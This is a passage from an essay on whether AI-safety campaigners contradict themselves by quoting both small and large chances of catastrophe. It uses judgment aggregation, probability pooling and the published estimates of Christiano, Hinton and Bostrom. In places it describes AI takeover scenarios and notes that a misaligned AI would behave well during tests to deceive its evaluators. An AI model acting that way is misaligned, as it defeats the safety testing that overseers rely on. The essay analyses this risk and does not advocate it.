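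This reasoning may come so easily partly because people often see the members of other groups as more alike than the members of their own, a tendency called the outgroup homogeneity effect. In a study published in 1982, the psychologists Bernadette Park and Myron Rothbart recruited 90 women from three sororities at the University of Oregon, about 30 from each (described in Dixon 2017, *Key Study*). They chose houses that were close together and had similar values. The women rated how similar the members of each sorority were to one another, from 0 (extremely dissimilar) to 9 (extremely similar), on ten characteristics, including studiousness, dress and how much the members partied. Members of all three sororities rated their own house as more varied than outsiders did. Because both members and outsiders rated every sorority, the pattern can't have come from one house really being more varied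 than the others.

A later review, *Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability* (Devos, Comby and Deschamps, 1996), covered more than 40 studies and found that people sometimes see their own group as the more uniform one. It left out studies that found no difference, so we can't tell from it how often either pattern occurs. *Role of Meaningful Subgroups in Explaining Differences in Perceived Variability* offers a plausible explanation for why people might see more variety in their own group. Participants divided their own group into more subgroups than they did the other group, and the difference in perceived variety disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. People asked to sort a group's members into meaningful subgroups also saw more variety in that group than people who had not sorted them.

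Sceptics are outsiders to the AI safety movement, so they are likely to notice fewer differences within it than its members do. Telling them that one group thinks disaster is nearly certain and another puts the chance at ten percent may help. But the effect doesn't show that the outsiders are wrong, because Park and Rothbart compared two sets of impressions with each other, and either set could have been further from the truth. The effect should also lead campaigners to see their critics as more alike than they are.

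### What pairs of statements can reveal

Suppose a researcher collects public statements about AI risk and finds that 30 percent argue from a small chance of catastrophe, while 70 percent call catastrophe likely. These totals could come from a movement in which 30 percent of the speakers always argue from a small chance and the rest always call catastrophe likely. They could also come from a movement in which every speaker switches between the two at random, arguing from a small chance 30 percent of the time. Gathering more statements at random from a large movement wouldn't tell the researcher which kind it was, because both would keep producing the same percentages.

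It does help to collect two statements from each speaker. The chance that a switcher makes one of each kind is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 percent, where the 2 is there because either kind can come first. Among people who never switch, the chance is zero. With 100 speakers, the researcher should expect roughly these numbers:

| Movement | Small chance both times | One of each | Likely both times |
|---|---|---|---|
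| Two separate groups | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Everybody switches | 9 | 42 | 49 |

Both rows have the same totals, with 60 statements about a small chance and 140 that call catastrophe likely. This is Robinson's point about margins and cells. The totals limit how many pairs can be mixed but don't determine the number. If 30 percent of the speakers argue from a small chance in their first statement and 30 percent do so in their second, anywhere from zero to 60 percent of the pairs can be mixed.

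Even a sample of ten speakers can provide evidence about whether everyone switches. If everyone did, the chance of finding no mixed pair among the ten would be 0.58 to the tenth power, or about 0.4 percent. Someone who initially thought the two movements equally likely should, after seeing ten unmixed pairs, consider separate groups about 230 times as likely as universal switching. The 30 and 70 percent totals alone would not have changed that person's estimate.

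A critic could instead claim that only some speakers switch. Suppose one in ten does and the other nine are consistent. Then only 4.2 percent of pairs should be mixed, and a sample of ten speakers has about a 65 percent chance of containing no mixed pair. A researcher who found none and reported that nobody switches would be wrong. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mixed pair, the researcher would need about 70 speakers.

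Studying the same ten people more closely has limited value because the group may not include a switcher. With ten statements from each person, a switcher has a 97 percent chance of using both framings at least once, but there is a 35 percent chance that none of the ten is a switcher. For a total of 100 statements, it is better to take two from each of 50 people than ten from each of ten, because this reduces the chance of missing every switcher from 36 percent to 12 percent.

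The dice are also a poor model of what critics allege, that people switch between claims to suit the argument. Such a speaker might call catastrophe likely among supporters but fall back on a small chance whenever a sceptic objects. This person would produce a mixed pair of statements whenever one interview was friendly and the other hostile, but never when both were friendly. A researcher looking for such people should therefore choose statements from different settings. Even then, a mixed pair would only be a reason to look closer, since the speaker might have changed their mind between interviews or granted a sceptic's lower number for the sake of discussion.

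### Three consistent members and an inconsistent majority

The group discussed so far has no position of its own, only members with positions. Some groups do vote and publish what they decide. The official positions of such a group can contradict each other even if each member's views are consistent.

A group's majority judgments can contradict each other even when each member's judgments are consistent. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces the theory of this problem to Kornhauser and Sager, who described it in courts, and to the philosopher Philip Pettit, who called the general version the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use the example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. One judge thinks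 the contract was valid but the defendant didn't break it. Another thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade but the contract was invalid. The third thinks the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. A majority therefore thinks the contract was valid, and a majority thinks there was a breach, but only one of the three judges thinks the defendant is liable.

List's web page *Paradoxes* gives a version about carbon emissions and global warming, and its logical form fits AI equally well. Suppose that a campaign group has three members, who vote on three statements:

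| Member | Extinction is likely | If extinction is likely, a ban is needed | A ban is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ben thinks extinction is likely, but that a ban would only drive the work into secret laboratories. Cleo would want a ban if extinction were likely, but doesn't think it is. The third member thinks extinction is likely and therefore wants a ban. By majority vote, the group holds that extinction is likely, that a ban is needed if it is, and that no ban is needed. These positions contradict each other, but each member is consistent because none of them holds all three.

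A group can also come to contradict itself gradually. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending. The earlier votes limit what the party can consistently decide in September, but the majority may then consist of different people. Press releases that a campaign group issues months apart could conflict for the same reason.

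Not every disagreement makes the group's position inconsistent. Suppose we replace Cleo with someone like Ord, who favours a moratorium without thinking catastrophe likely. This member would reject "extinction is likely" and accept the other two statements. The majority would then accept all three, and the group's position would be consistent, although only Ada agrees with all of it. We therefore learn no more about the individual members' views from a consistent group position than from an inconsistent one.

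List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They looked for a rule for turning members' judgments into group judgments that would work for any combination of rational individual opinions, give no member special weight, and decide every statement by the same method, using only the members' judgments on that statement. The group's judgments also had to be rational, meaning complete (the group accepts every statement on the agenda or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). No rule meets all these conditions, even for a group of two, if the agenda contains two independent statements, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction.

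A real group therefore has to give something up. It could let one person decide, which treats its members unequally. It could vote only on the premises and deduce the rest, but then the group in the table would call for a ban that two of its three members oppose. Or it could adopt a statement only if a large enough majority accepts it. With three statements on the agenda, a threshold of more than two thirds guarantees consistency. In a group of three that means unanimity, and Ada, Ben and Cleo are not unanimous about any of the statements, so their group would take no position on them.

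Majority views can also be consistent if an odd number of members happen to hold opinions that let them be arranged in a row so that, on every statement, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so its views are as consistent as that person's. Ada, Ben and Cleo can't be arranged this way. A coalition without a common decision-making body can't count on such an arrangement either, and it has nobody who could impose any of the other solutions.

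### A probability that nobody holds

List and Pettit confine their theorem to all-or-nothing judgments and treat combining people's credences as a separate task. The critic could therefore reply that the movement may have a credence of its own, somewhere between its members' estimates, and could judge everybody's public statements against it.

Take a group of two, in which one member puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent and the other puts it at 10. The simple average is 52.5 percent. Another common method is to average the log-odds, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The members' odds are 19:1 and 1:9, so the pooled odds are

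√(19 × 1/9) ≈ 1.45

or about 59 percent. Neither member holds either of these figures, and neither would accept them. Someone who reported that the group was "59 percent sure" would be describing a state of moderate uncertainty that nobody in the group is in.

Taking a simple average gives different results depending on whether the group averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both members learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe. Their estimates rise to about 97 and 18 percent, which average about 58. But if the group averages first and then doubles the odds, it gets about 69 percent. Averaging the log-odds gives about 74 percent in either order, which is a good reason to prefer it. However, the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so if one member answers zero and nobody answers 100 percent, the pooled estimate is zero, whatever the others think. Any one of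 the participants who answered zero in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could have had this effect.

Who counts as a member matters even more. If nine people at 10 percent join one person at 95 percent, the simple average falls to 18.5 percent and the log-odds average to about 16 percent. A loose movement has no membership list to settle whether the ratio should be one to one or one to nine. Even with a fixed list of people, it isn't obvious which average to use. At the February 2026 summit, the mean estimate was nine points above the median, and a critic could pick whichever made a given public statement look worse.

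A critic can't show that a speaker has misrepresented the movement's probability estimate, because the movement has no obvious single estimate. A speaker who says 10 percent or 95 percent should answer for their own estimate. A spokesperson who says "we think" is in a harder position and ought to explain who "we" are and how they arrived at the figure.

### Who has to prove what

The heterogeneity reply therefore shows that a group's mixed messages don't prove that any member contradicts themselves. Some members may still switch between messages. Similarly, if a teacher accuses Tom of copying because the essays in his class resemble each other, the teacher has no case against Tom, but Tom may still have copied.

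A critic who says that a particular campaigner switches between messages should produce at least two statements by that campaigner, and show that both address the same question and that the campaigner didn't honestly change their mind in between. This is reasonable to ask because campaigners leave a long public record of interviews, posts and testimony.

People who give the reply also need evidence if they overstate it. They can point out that the critic hasn't shown that anyone switches, and the gap in the critic's argument is enough to support that. But if they say that nobody switches, they are making a claim about every speaker in the movement. Surveys can't support that claim, because they record people's estimates and not what they say from one interview to the next. Even a clean record for 70 speakers would not be conclusive, since a sample of that size could miss a small share of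 speakers who switch.

Some critics complain that the public is getting a confusing message, without accusing anyone in particular. The totals are the right evidence for this complaint. Facts about groups can matter in their own right. According to Harvard Medical School, researchers who reanalysed Robinson's study did not dispute the calculations, but thought that others had read too much into them and had come to overemphasise data about individuals. A critic worried about the public's confusion doesn't need to find anyone who switched messages, and replying that different people were speaking only explains how the confusion arose.

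## When one speaker uses both a small and a large probability

The second step of the heterogeneity reply matches each framing to people whose own estimates fit it, but some people use both framings. Bensinger, who ran one of the surveys of safety researchers, wrote in an essay about machine-learning researchers that he considered extreme disasters "very likely, not just a tail risk to hedge against", and that he was looking for any hope of survival. He also argued there that researchers who consider the danger only moderately likely ought to act on it too. Quoted out of context, the two passages could look like the contradiction that newspaper readers complain about.

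### Granting the listener's number

Bensinger was making a concessive argument, which grants the listener's lower probability for the sake of discussion and shows that the conclusion still follows. Suppose a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 5 percent. The speaker puts that chance at 95 percent and the listener puts it at 10. Both estimates are above 5 percent, so both people have reason to take the precaution even though they disagree about the risk. The speaker asserts the 95 percent estimate and the 5 percent threshold, but not the listener's 10 percent estimate. Doctors argue this way when they are sure that a mole is cancerous but tell a reluctant patient that even a one in ten chance would be reason enough to remove it.

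The argument is valid, but it only supports measures that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would justify. Suppose a worldwide ban on superintelligence would prevent catastrophe, but would do as much harm, through delayed cures and heavy-handed enforcement, as a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Someone at 95 percent should support the ban and someone at 10 percent should oppose it. A campaigner who wins agreement by saying "even 10 percent would be enough" and then treats the listener as having agreed to the ban has cheated by changing the conclusion, not the probability. Ord puts the risk at about 10 percent and favours a moratorium, so someone with that estimate can support strong measures, but they need a further argument about how much harm the measures would do.

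A forum commenter made a cruder version of the argument, reasoning that because the stakes are so high, people who believe there is even a 1 percent chance of doom must treat it "as an absolute certainty". The commenter credited this logic to Batman and Dick Cheney. High stakes can make a small probability important, but they can't make it reasonable to act as if it were a large one. For example, an operation might kill one patient in twenty but cure a disease that is otherwise always fatal. Patients who certainly have the disease should accept the operation. Patients with a 1 percent chance of having it should refuse, because the operation is five times as likely to kill them as the disease is.

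Even a valid concessive argument can mislead. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation expect each other to be as informative as the exchange requires, which he called the maxim of quantity. A parent of four who says "I have two children" is strictly telling the truth, since anyone with four children has two, but the listener will believe there are only two. Similarly, someone who hears "even ten percent would be enough" will assume that the speaker's own estimate is near ten percent, because a speaker with a much higher estimate would normally mention it.

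Grice also pointed out that speakers can cancel such an implication without contradicting themselves. For example, a speaker can say, "Even ten percent would be enough, and I think the real figure is far higher." Bensinger cancelled the implication by stating his own view in the same essay. He also said he was not arguing that preventing extinction should be a top priority even if extinction was very unlikely.

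Other speakers leave their own estimate out. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told 80,000 Hours that the world would presumably agree not to accept "a whole-number percent risk of completely destroying human civilisation" to get AI's benefits sooner. This is a claim about how much risk is acceptable, and Barnes could consistently make it whether she put the risk at 1 percent or 50.

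A similar problem arises when people publish only the bottom of their range. In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft report, Bensinger cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years. That figure was for the arrival of the technology, not for catastrophe. Bensinger accepted that a lower bound is easier to defend and may be enough to justify the work, but objected that readers never learn the actual estimate and come away "anchored to the lowest number in your range of reasonable predictions". He thought that many such decisions, each reasonable by itself, had left effective altruists with a skewed picture of the danger. Carlsmith replied that exaggerating to be on the safe side carries risks too, and that his report had aimed neither to understate nor to exaggerate the risk.

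Bensinger's complaint is fair, and it helps explain why honest people get accused of switching estimates. Someone who writes "at least 10 percent" one year and "about 50 percent" the next may have believed 50 all along, but will seem to have changed their mind. People still give lower bounds in this way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Hubinger specified the outcome and the period, which is more than most people do, but "over 10 percent" could still mean anything from 11 percent to 90 percent.

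### Christiano's seven numbers

In one interview with the podcast Bankless in April 2023, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, and "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) quotes both estimates but has the lower one in its headline, while the headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity* has the higher one. People who saw only the headlines could have concluded that Christiano had changed his mind within days, or that one of the publications had misquoted him.

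The two figures answer different questions. Christiano published a fuller list at the time of the interview, largely, as he explained, because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces the list and turns it into diagrams. The estimate of roughly 50 percent is the sum of three parts:

22% (AI takes over) + 9% (most people die for other reasons) + 15% (some other irreversible mistake) = 46%

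The second part includes wars and terrorism that AI makes more destructive. The third includes a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, and people driving themselves crazy. In discussion with readers, Christiano added estimates of what would happen if nobody tried to prevent a takeover. In the table, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| What the estimate covers | Christiano's figure in 2023 |
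|---|---|
| Most people die because of an AI takeover within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
| AI systems that people built take over | 15% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI, from a takeover or otherwise | 20% |
| AI takes over, including AI that other AI built | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| AI systems that people built take over, if nobody tries to prevent it | 50% |
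| AI eventually takes over, if nobody ever tries to prevent it and nothing else goes wrong | 80–90% |

The same person can therefore sound like a member of the ten-percent group or almost like one of the near-certain group, without any change in beliefs. Christiano had doubts about the last two rows, because it is hard to say what "no effort" would mean when companies already have commercial reasons to keep their products under control. But he regarded the gap between his 50 percent and another participant's 95 percent as a real disagreement about how hard the problem is.

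Christiano's figures also vary from day to day. He warned readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Going from 33 to 66 percent quadruples the odds, but a difference that large between two of his interviews would be within the variation he had already acknowledged.

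When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, Axios quoted a new, starker warning from him. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and most people could die as a result. This doesn't show that he had become more pessimistic since 2023, though he may have. The warning applies only if alignment has not improved enough, and his 2023 estimates for a world that made no effort were already high.

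Christiano has done more than most people to distinguish his probabilities from one another, yet other people have conflated them. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a blog post from about seven weeks before the article in Fortune, lists him at 10 to 20 percent. More recent lists of P(doom) estimates give 50 percent. Karnofsky has had a similar experience. In 2022 he wrote that, assuming transformative AI came soon, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90 percent. He was describing which views he considered overconfident, but lists now give "10–90%" as his P(doom).

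Someone can use several figures dishonestly, and *Varieties of Doom* describes something close to this. The author imagines being asked in 1900 for the probability of doom from the greenhouse effect and answering 20 percent. The questioner then demands a ban on heavy machinery, or at least on private ownership of it, as if the number alone settled which measures were needed. The author objects that lumping outcomes together also lumps together the ways they might come about. Someone would make this mistake with Christiano's figures by quoting 46 percent in support of a measure that only prevents takeovers. He put the chance of a takeover at 22 percent, so more than half of the risk would remain even if the measure worked perfectly. Christiano doesn't appear to have argued this way, but a campaigner who quoted him might.

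### Hinton's private and public estimates

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given two probabilities for what seems to be the same danger. In a Q&A with METR in June 2024, he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50 percent, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He arrived at 10 to 20 percent after taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

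The higher figure is based on Hinton's own reasoning, and forecasters call this kind of estimate an independent impression. The lower figure is an all-things-considered estimate, which also counts other people's disagreement as evidence. Having both is normal. If you add up a restaurant bill and an equally careful friend gets a different total, you should be less confident in yours, even if you can't find a mistake in it.

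The adjustment can be large. Suppose one expert's own reasoning suggests 60 percent, and an equally well-informed colleague says 4 percent. Their odds are 3:2 and 1:24. Averaging the log-odds gives

√(3/2 × 1/24) = 1/4

which is odds of one to four, or 20 percent. The first expert could truthfully report either 60 or 20, as long as listeners know which kind of figure they are getting.

Hinton gave METR's audience both figures and the reason for the difference in a single answer. Most people have heard only the lower figure. TechSpot quotes Hinton as agreeing with Elon Musk that there is a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI taking over, "but that's just a wild guess". More than two years after the session at METR, Axios was still reporting 10 to 20 percent as Hinton's estimate.

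Hinton has not contradicted himself, but reporting only the adjusted figure causes a problem, because other people will adjust it again. Suppose the first expert publishes only the 20 percent, and the colleague publishes 4 percent. A journalist who averages the two published figures in the same way will get about 9 percent, because the colleague's opinion has been counted twice. Giving each expert equal weight would still produce 20 percent. If many worried experts moderate their estimates before publishing them and unworried experts don't, readers will underestimate how worried experts are overall.

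Hinton's case also shows a problem with looking for switchers by collecting pairs of statements. A researcher might find "more than 50 percent" in the METR session and "10 to 20 percent" in a news interview. This would look like a clear case of switching until the researcher read the rest of Hinton's answer.

### The chance of disaster and the chance of preventing it

In 2015 Rob Wiblin wrote out a calculation to show that working on AI safety need not be a Pascal's mugging. It describes someone who believes three things:

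1. There is a 10 percent chance that humanity creates superintelligence within the next hundred years.
2. There is a 30 percent chance that people can solve the problem of making it safe if they work on it harder and earlier.
3. A suitable team of five, starting now and continuing for their whole careers, would contribute 1 percent of that 30 percent.

Multiplying these gives the chance that the team makes the difference:

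10% × 30% × 1% = 0.03%

Each member's share is 0.006 percent, or about one in 17,000. Wiblin checked the third figure by noting that five people would have increased the effort at the time by 20 percent, which made a contribution of 1 percent seem modest. He accepted that someone might find the numbers far too optimistic, but he wanted critics to argue about them rather than dismiss the work because the reasoning included a small probability.

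The same person could honestly quote much larger probabilities. If failing to solve the problem means catastrophe, these beliefs imply that catastrophe is about 70 percent likely once superintelligence exists, even with the extra work, and about 7 percent likely overall within the century. So without changing their beliefs, this person could tell one journalist that disaster is the likely result of building superintelligence, tell another that there is a 7 percent chance of disaster, and tell a friend that one career has a one in 17,000 chance of preventing it.

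Only the last of these probabilities determines whether the friend is listening to a Pascal's mugging. Thornley illustrates this with a story in which God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, and the stranger replies that it can't be one, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50 percent. That chance is indeed 50 percent, but this gives you no reason to hand over the wallet.

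Campaigners confuse two probabilities when a critic doubts that a donation will achieve anything and they answer that P(doom) is high. The critic notices that they have swapped a tiny probability for a large one, but the campaigners may not have noticed that the two are about different things. Critics make the opposite mistake when they hear that one person's work has a tiny chance of success and conclude that the danger itself must be remote. These two mistakes, which better arithmetic would correct without anyone changing an estimate, could explain much of what people call oscillation.

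*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposes one in a million as a conservative limit below which a probability is too small to act on, because people routinely guard against dangers at least that unlikely without seeming foolish. Pilots rehearse engine failures, for example, although the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash is below one in a million per flight. Wiblin's figure of one in 17,000 is about sixty times the proposed limit.

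The comparison is less reliable than it looks because the result depends on how one divides up the work. If a career of 80,000 hours has a one in 17,000 chance of success, each hour contributes a chance of less than one in a billion. It would be silly to conclude that the career is worthwhile but none of its hours are. The post already addresses this problem with the example of looking both ways before crossing the road, which hardly matters on any one occasion but matters a good deal over a lifetime. It suggests counting a risk as ordinary if at least one reasonable way of dividing it gives a probability above the limit.

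Wiblin's figures are also guesses, whereas airlines have records of millions of flights. If each of his three figures were ten times too high, the chance for each team member would fall from one in 17,000 to one in 17 million. A commenter under *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argued that this kind of uncertainty really worries people. In the commenter's view, a tiny probability is fine if it is well established, but not if it comes from multiplying several rough guesses.

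A career in AI safety could also do harm. A commenter under Thornley's post wrote that most people who work in the field think some of its respected projects make catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that the calculation should include this possibility. If a career has a 0.006 percent chance of preventing catastrophe and a 0.005 percent chance of causing one, it lowers the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. If the two chances are equal, the work has no expected benefit, however large P(doom) is.

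### Bostrom's calculation and his book

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the hardest case because he is well known for versions of both framings. In 2013 he calculated that, even on cautious assumptions about how many people might live in the future, lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. That reduction is a probability of 10^-8, so the calculation implies a future worth at least 10^16 lives.

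A year later he published *Superintelligence*, the book that brought the danger of AI to a wide audience. One chapter, "Is the default outcome doom?", makes the case for taking that possibility very seriously. It argues that the first superintelligence might gain enough of a lead to shape the future by itself, and that its intelligence would not guarantee goals we would recognise as good. Almost any goal would also give it a reason to acquire resources, including those people depend on and the atoms people are made of.

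The two works are about different quantities. The 2013 calculation gives the value of reducing the risk by a tiny amount, which is the same whether the risk starts at 90 percent or 10 percent. The chapter is about what would probably happen if somebody built superintelligence without taking special care. Someone could consistently think that superintelligence is dangerous by default, that people will probably take enough care, and that even a tiny improvement in their chances is worth a great deal.

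Readers easily confuse a small change in a risk with a small risk. A 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom presented a version of the calculation as showing that extinction matters "no matter how improbable" it may be. This reading is not absurd, since eliminating a risk of 10^-8 would produce the same benefit as reducing a larger risk by that amount. But it makes a calculation that works for any level of risk look like a claim that the risk is tiny. Wiblin reported that when he asked Bostrom about the passage, Bostrom said he had never put the argument that way to the journalist. That may well be true, but the calculation was already in print, so the journalist could have found it there.

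The book never gives a number, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructed its central thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible *default* outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence, which is itself "a serious possibility". Bostrom summarizes the argument by saying that the first superintelligence "may" be able to shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike ours, and "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources. A reader could take "may" and "could easily" to imply a 5 percent chance of catastrophe or an 80 percent chance. Carlsmith also noted that Bostrom assigns no probabilities to his premises, which leaves the implied P(doom) ambiguous.

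The chapter is also little help in estimating the probability. Bostrom considers the objection that engineers would test an AI before releasing it, and replies that an AI with bad intentions would have every reason to behave well during the tests. This is a good reason to put less trust in reassuring results, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the bad intentions are.

Bostrom therefore does not contradict himself, partly because his statements are too imprecise to contradict each other. A critic can reasonably fault him for that imprecision. He published a calculation in which a minute reduction in risk outweighs a hundred million lives, and then a book that treats doom as a plausible default outcome, so he can expect people to ask how likely he thinks doom is.

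### What real switching would look like

The cases so far suggest what a critic would have to show in order to prove that a particular person switches. There are four conditions:

1. The speaker asserts that catastrophe is likely, as their own view, and makes clear which outcome, period and assumptions they have in mind.
2. When someone challenges this, the speaker asserts a much lower probability of the same thing, also as their own view, or claims to have meant only that all along.
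3. The speaker has not learned anything that would explain the change.
4. Once the challenge is over, the speaker goes back to the first claim.

The second condition excludes probabilities granted only for the sake of argument, because someone who says "even if it were 10 percent" is not asserting that it is 10 percent. The third excludes people who honestly change their minds. The fourth matters because someone who retreats from an exaggeration and does not return to it has corrected a mistake, which critics should welcome.

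None of Bensinger, Christiano, Hinton and Bostrom meets all four conditions, and critics don't seem to have published a case of anyone who does. The commenter who made the motte-and-bailey allegation in the forum thread about George Eliot named nobody. The lack of published cases doesn't show that nobody switches, because conversations at conferences and dinner tables, where people are most likely to improvise, leave no record.

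A comment under Wiblin's post is some evidence of the temptation. The commenter described the argument from tiny probabilities as a useful fallback against someone who thinks the work will almost certainly fail. The commenter saw the appeal, but thought people should instead argue that they can probably solve the problem.

A commenter under *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* described something closer to switching in school debating competitions. One debater says that a disaster is 1 percent likely. The opponent spends a minute on each of two objections, which lower the estimate to 0.1 percent and then to 0.01 percent, and has no time to present five more that are just as good. The first debater, unable to answer the objections, says that the expected loss is still enormous even at 0.01 percent.

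This debater retreats but never returns to the original claim, so the fourth condition is not met. Each new figure may be sincere, but the debater fails to anticipate the next one. If two objections have each reduced the estimate tenfold and there are five more of the same quality to come, the debater should already expect to end up near one in a billion. No objection can change this debater's conclusion, because the stakes are always large enough to make up for the latest drop in probability. The same test is useful for AI risk. A campaigner whose estimate falls from 50 percent to 5 percent under questioning should be able to say at what figure they would stop recommending the same measures.

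The oscillation charge remains unproven as an accusation that particular people contradict themselves. A milder version is justified, because several prominent people have quoted thresholds, lower bounds or adjusted figures without also giving their own estimates, leaving audiences to guess which question each number was meant to answer. The second step of the heterogeneity reply is no stronger than the original charge, since people who expect disaster sometimes argue from a small chance, and the same person can truthfully say both 15 percent and 50 percent. Differences between people explain some of the mixed messages, but a newspaper reader could find both framings in Christiano's statements alone.

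## Whether the stated estimates are the speakers' real ones

The third step of the heterogeneity reply is that people mean the figures they give in public. Suppose ten campaigners all privately put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent, but five of them tell politicians 10 percent because they think a higher figure would end the meeting. A newspaper reader would see five people saying 90 percent and five saying 10, as we would expect if the reply were correct. Yet all ten agree, and their stated figures differ only because they were speaking to different audiences.

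People who worry about AI have accused one another of something like this since at least 2023. The accusations tend to conflate four things that weaken the reply to different degrees. In the table, a senator asks a campaigner how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The campaigner privately thinks the chance is 60 percent, except in the last row.

| What the campaigner does | Possible answer | Effect on the heterogeneity reply |
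|---|---|---|
| States a false number | "About 10 percent." | The third step is false for this speaker |
| Withholds the number | "It's very hard to say." | Published figures may be sincere but unrepresentative |
| Chooses a milder emphasis | "I'd start with terrorists using AI to make bioweapons." | One person may send different messages to different audiences |
| Has no stable number | "A third", and next week "two thirds" | Small differences between people mean little |

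The third step is about the figures people give, so only a false figure contradicts it directly. If people with high estimates withhold them more often than people with low ones, the published range will be too low. Milder emphasis doesn't affect the third step, but it weakens the reply as an explanation, because one person can send a mixed message by sounding calm in a Senate hearing and frightened on a podcast.

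### The accusation of October 2023

Leahy and Alfour (2023) made the accusation most bluntly in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had helped found the AI company Conjecture and wanted to halt progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They had discussed this with AI safety researchers, investors, business peers and politicians, and too many had described the same plan, which was to back something more feasible than a halt and be tactical about what they said, without telling outright lies. These people reasoned that stopping would be ideal but that nobody could make it happen, and that asking for it would damage their credibility. Leahy and Alfour answered that hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the intention.

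Leahy and Alfour thought many people in AI safety were hiding their belief that a saner world would already have stopped and that, unless people stop, there is "more than a 10% chance we all die". They said these people had not stated this belief publicly and had been louder about other things, most recently responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to pause if its models become more dangerous than its safeguards can handle. They heard "the loudest silence" from Paul Christiano, whose work on these policies, they thought, was making the race look safe.

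Even if all of this were true, it would not mean that moderates secretly belong to the near-certain group. Someone hiding a belief in "more than 10 percent" may believe 15 percent. Ord had published a figure of one in ten three years earlier and had not been ostracized for it. The accusation is mostly about a policy preference, and the probability that goes with it is fairly ordinary.

Their evidence was thin. They named only Christiano as keeping silent and quoted none of the private conversations. They reported that most people "fumble" when challenged, and said that anyone who held the belief could easily prove them wrong by writing it down. But people who don't hold the belief have nothing to write down, so silence could mean either that someone is hiding the belief or that they don't hold it. They also said that some people, when pressed, turn out to want to keep racing, which suggests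 that not everyone they suspected was hiding the same thing.

The definition of lying in Leahy and Gabe's post also met objections. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is likelier to pass, as long as they don't misrepresent what they would prefer. On LessWrong, Daniel Filan observed that people who never mention their weekly iron supplement predictably leave others with a false belief, but nobody calls them liars. Both objections are correct about what the word "lying" means. They do less to excuse a campaigner who withholds an estimate when asked directly about extinction, because the estimate is what the listener wants to know.

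### What the accused said they believed

Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often said the risk would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, though he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and that he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. If the accusation was that he had hidden a probability above 10 percent, it was plainly wrong, because he had given his figures on a podcast in April, and that October a campaign truck drove around London's Parliament Square with a video of him stating them.

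Ryan Greenblatt, who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups under attack, doubted that they believed the sentence. His own estimate of the risk of doom, which he described as not well considered, was 35 percent, more than three times the 10 percent in Leahy and Alfour's sentence. He could still reject their sentence because it gave the risk *unless* people stop. He thought that well-designed scaling policies, if a regulator required them, could bring the risk below 5 percent, partly by forcing a stop where one seemed necessary.

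Another participant, Joe Collman, pointed out that the sentence was ambiguous. It could mean the risk if people don't stop today, but Collman thought that failing to stop today obviously doesn't by itself put the chance of everyone dying above 10 percent. Or it could mean the risk if people never stop under any circumstances, which he doubted many people were considering. Greenblatt also complained that the post treated a pause in training larger models as the same thing as a halt to all progress, including better chips and algorithms. He doubted that the pause would help much, and thought that a halt to chip production would help a good deal but would be extremely hard to bring about. Somebody with views like these may avoid saying "we should stop" simply because it would take ten minutes to explain what they mean. Still, Greenblatt agreed that people and companies should state their views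 on the risk clearly, and he found it "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to gain power.

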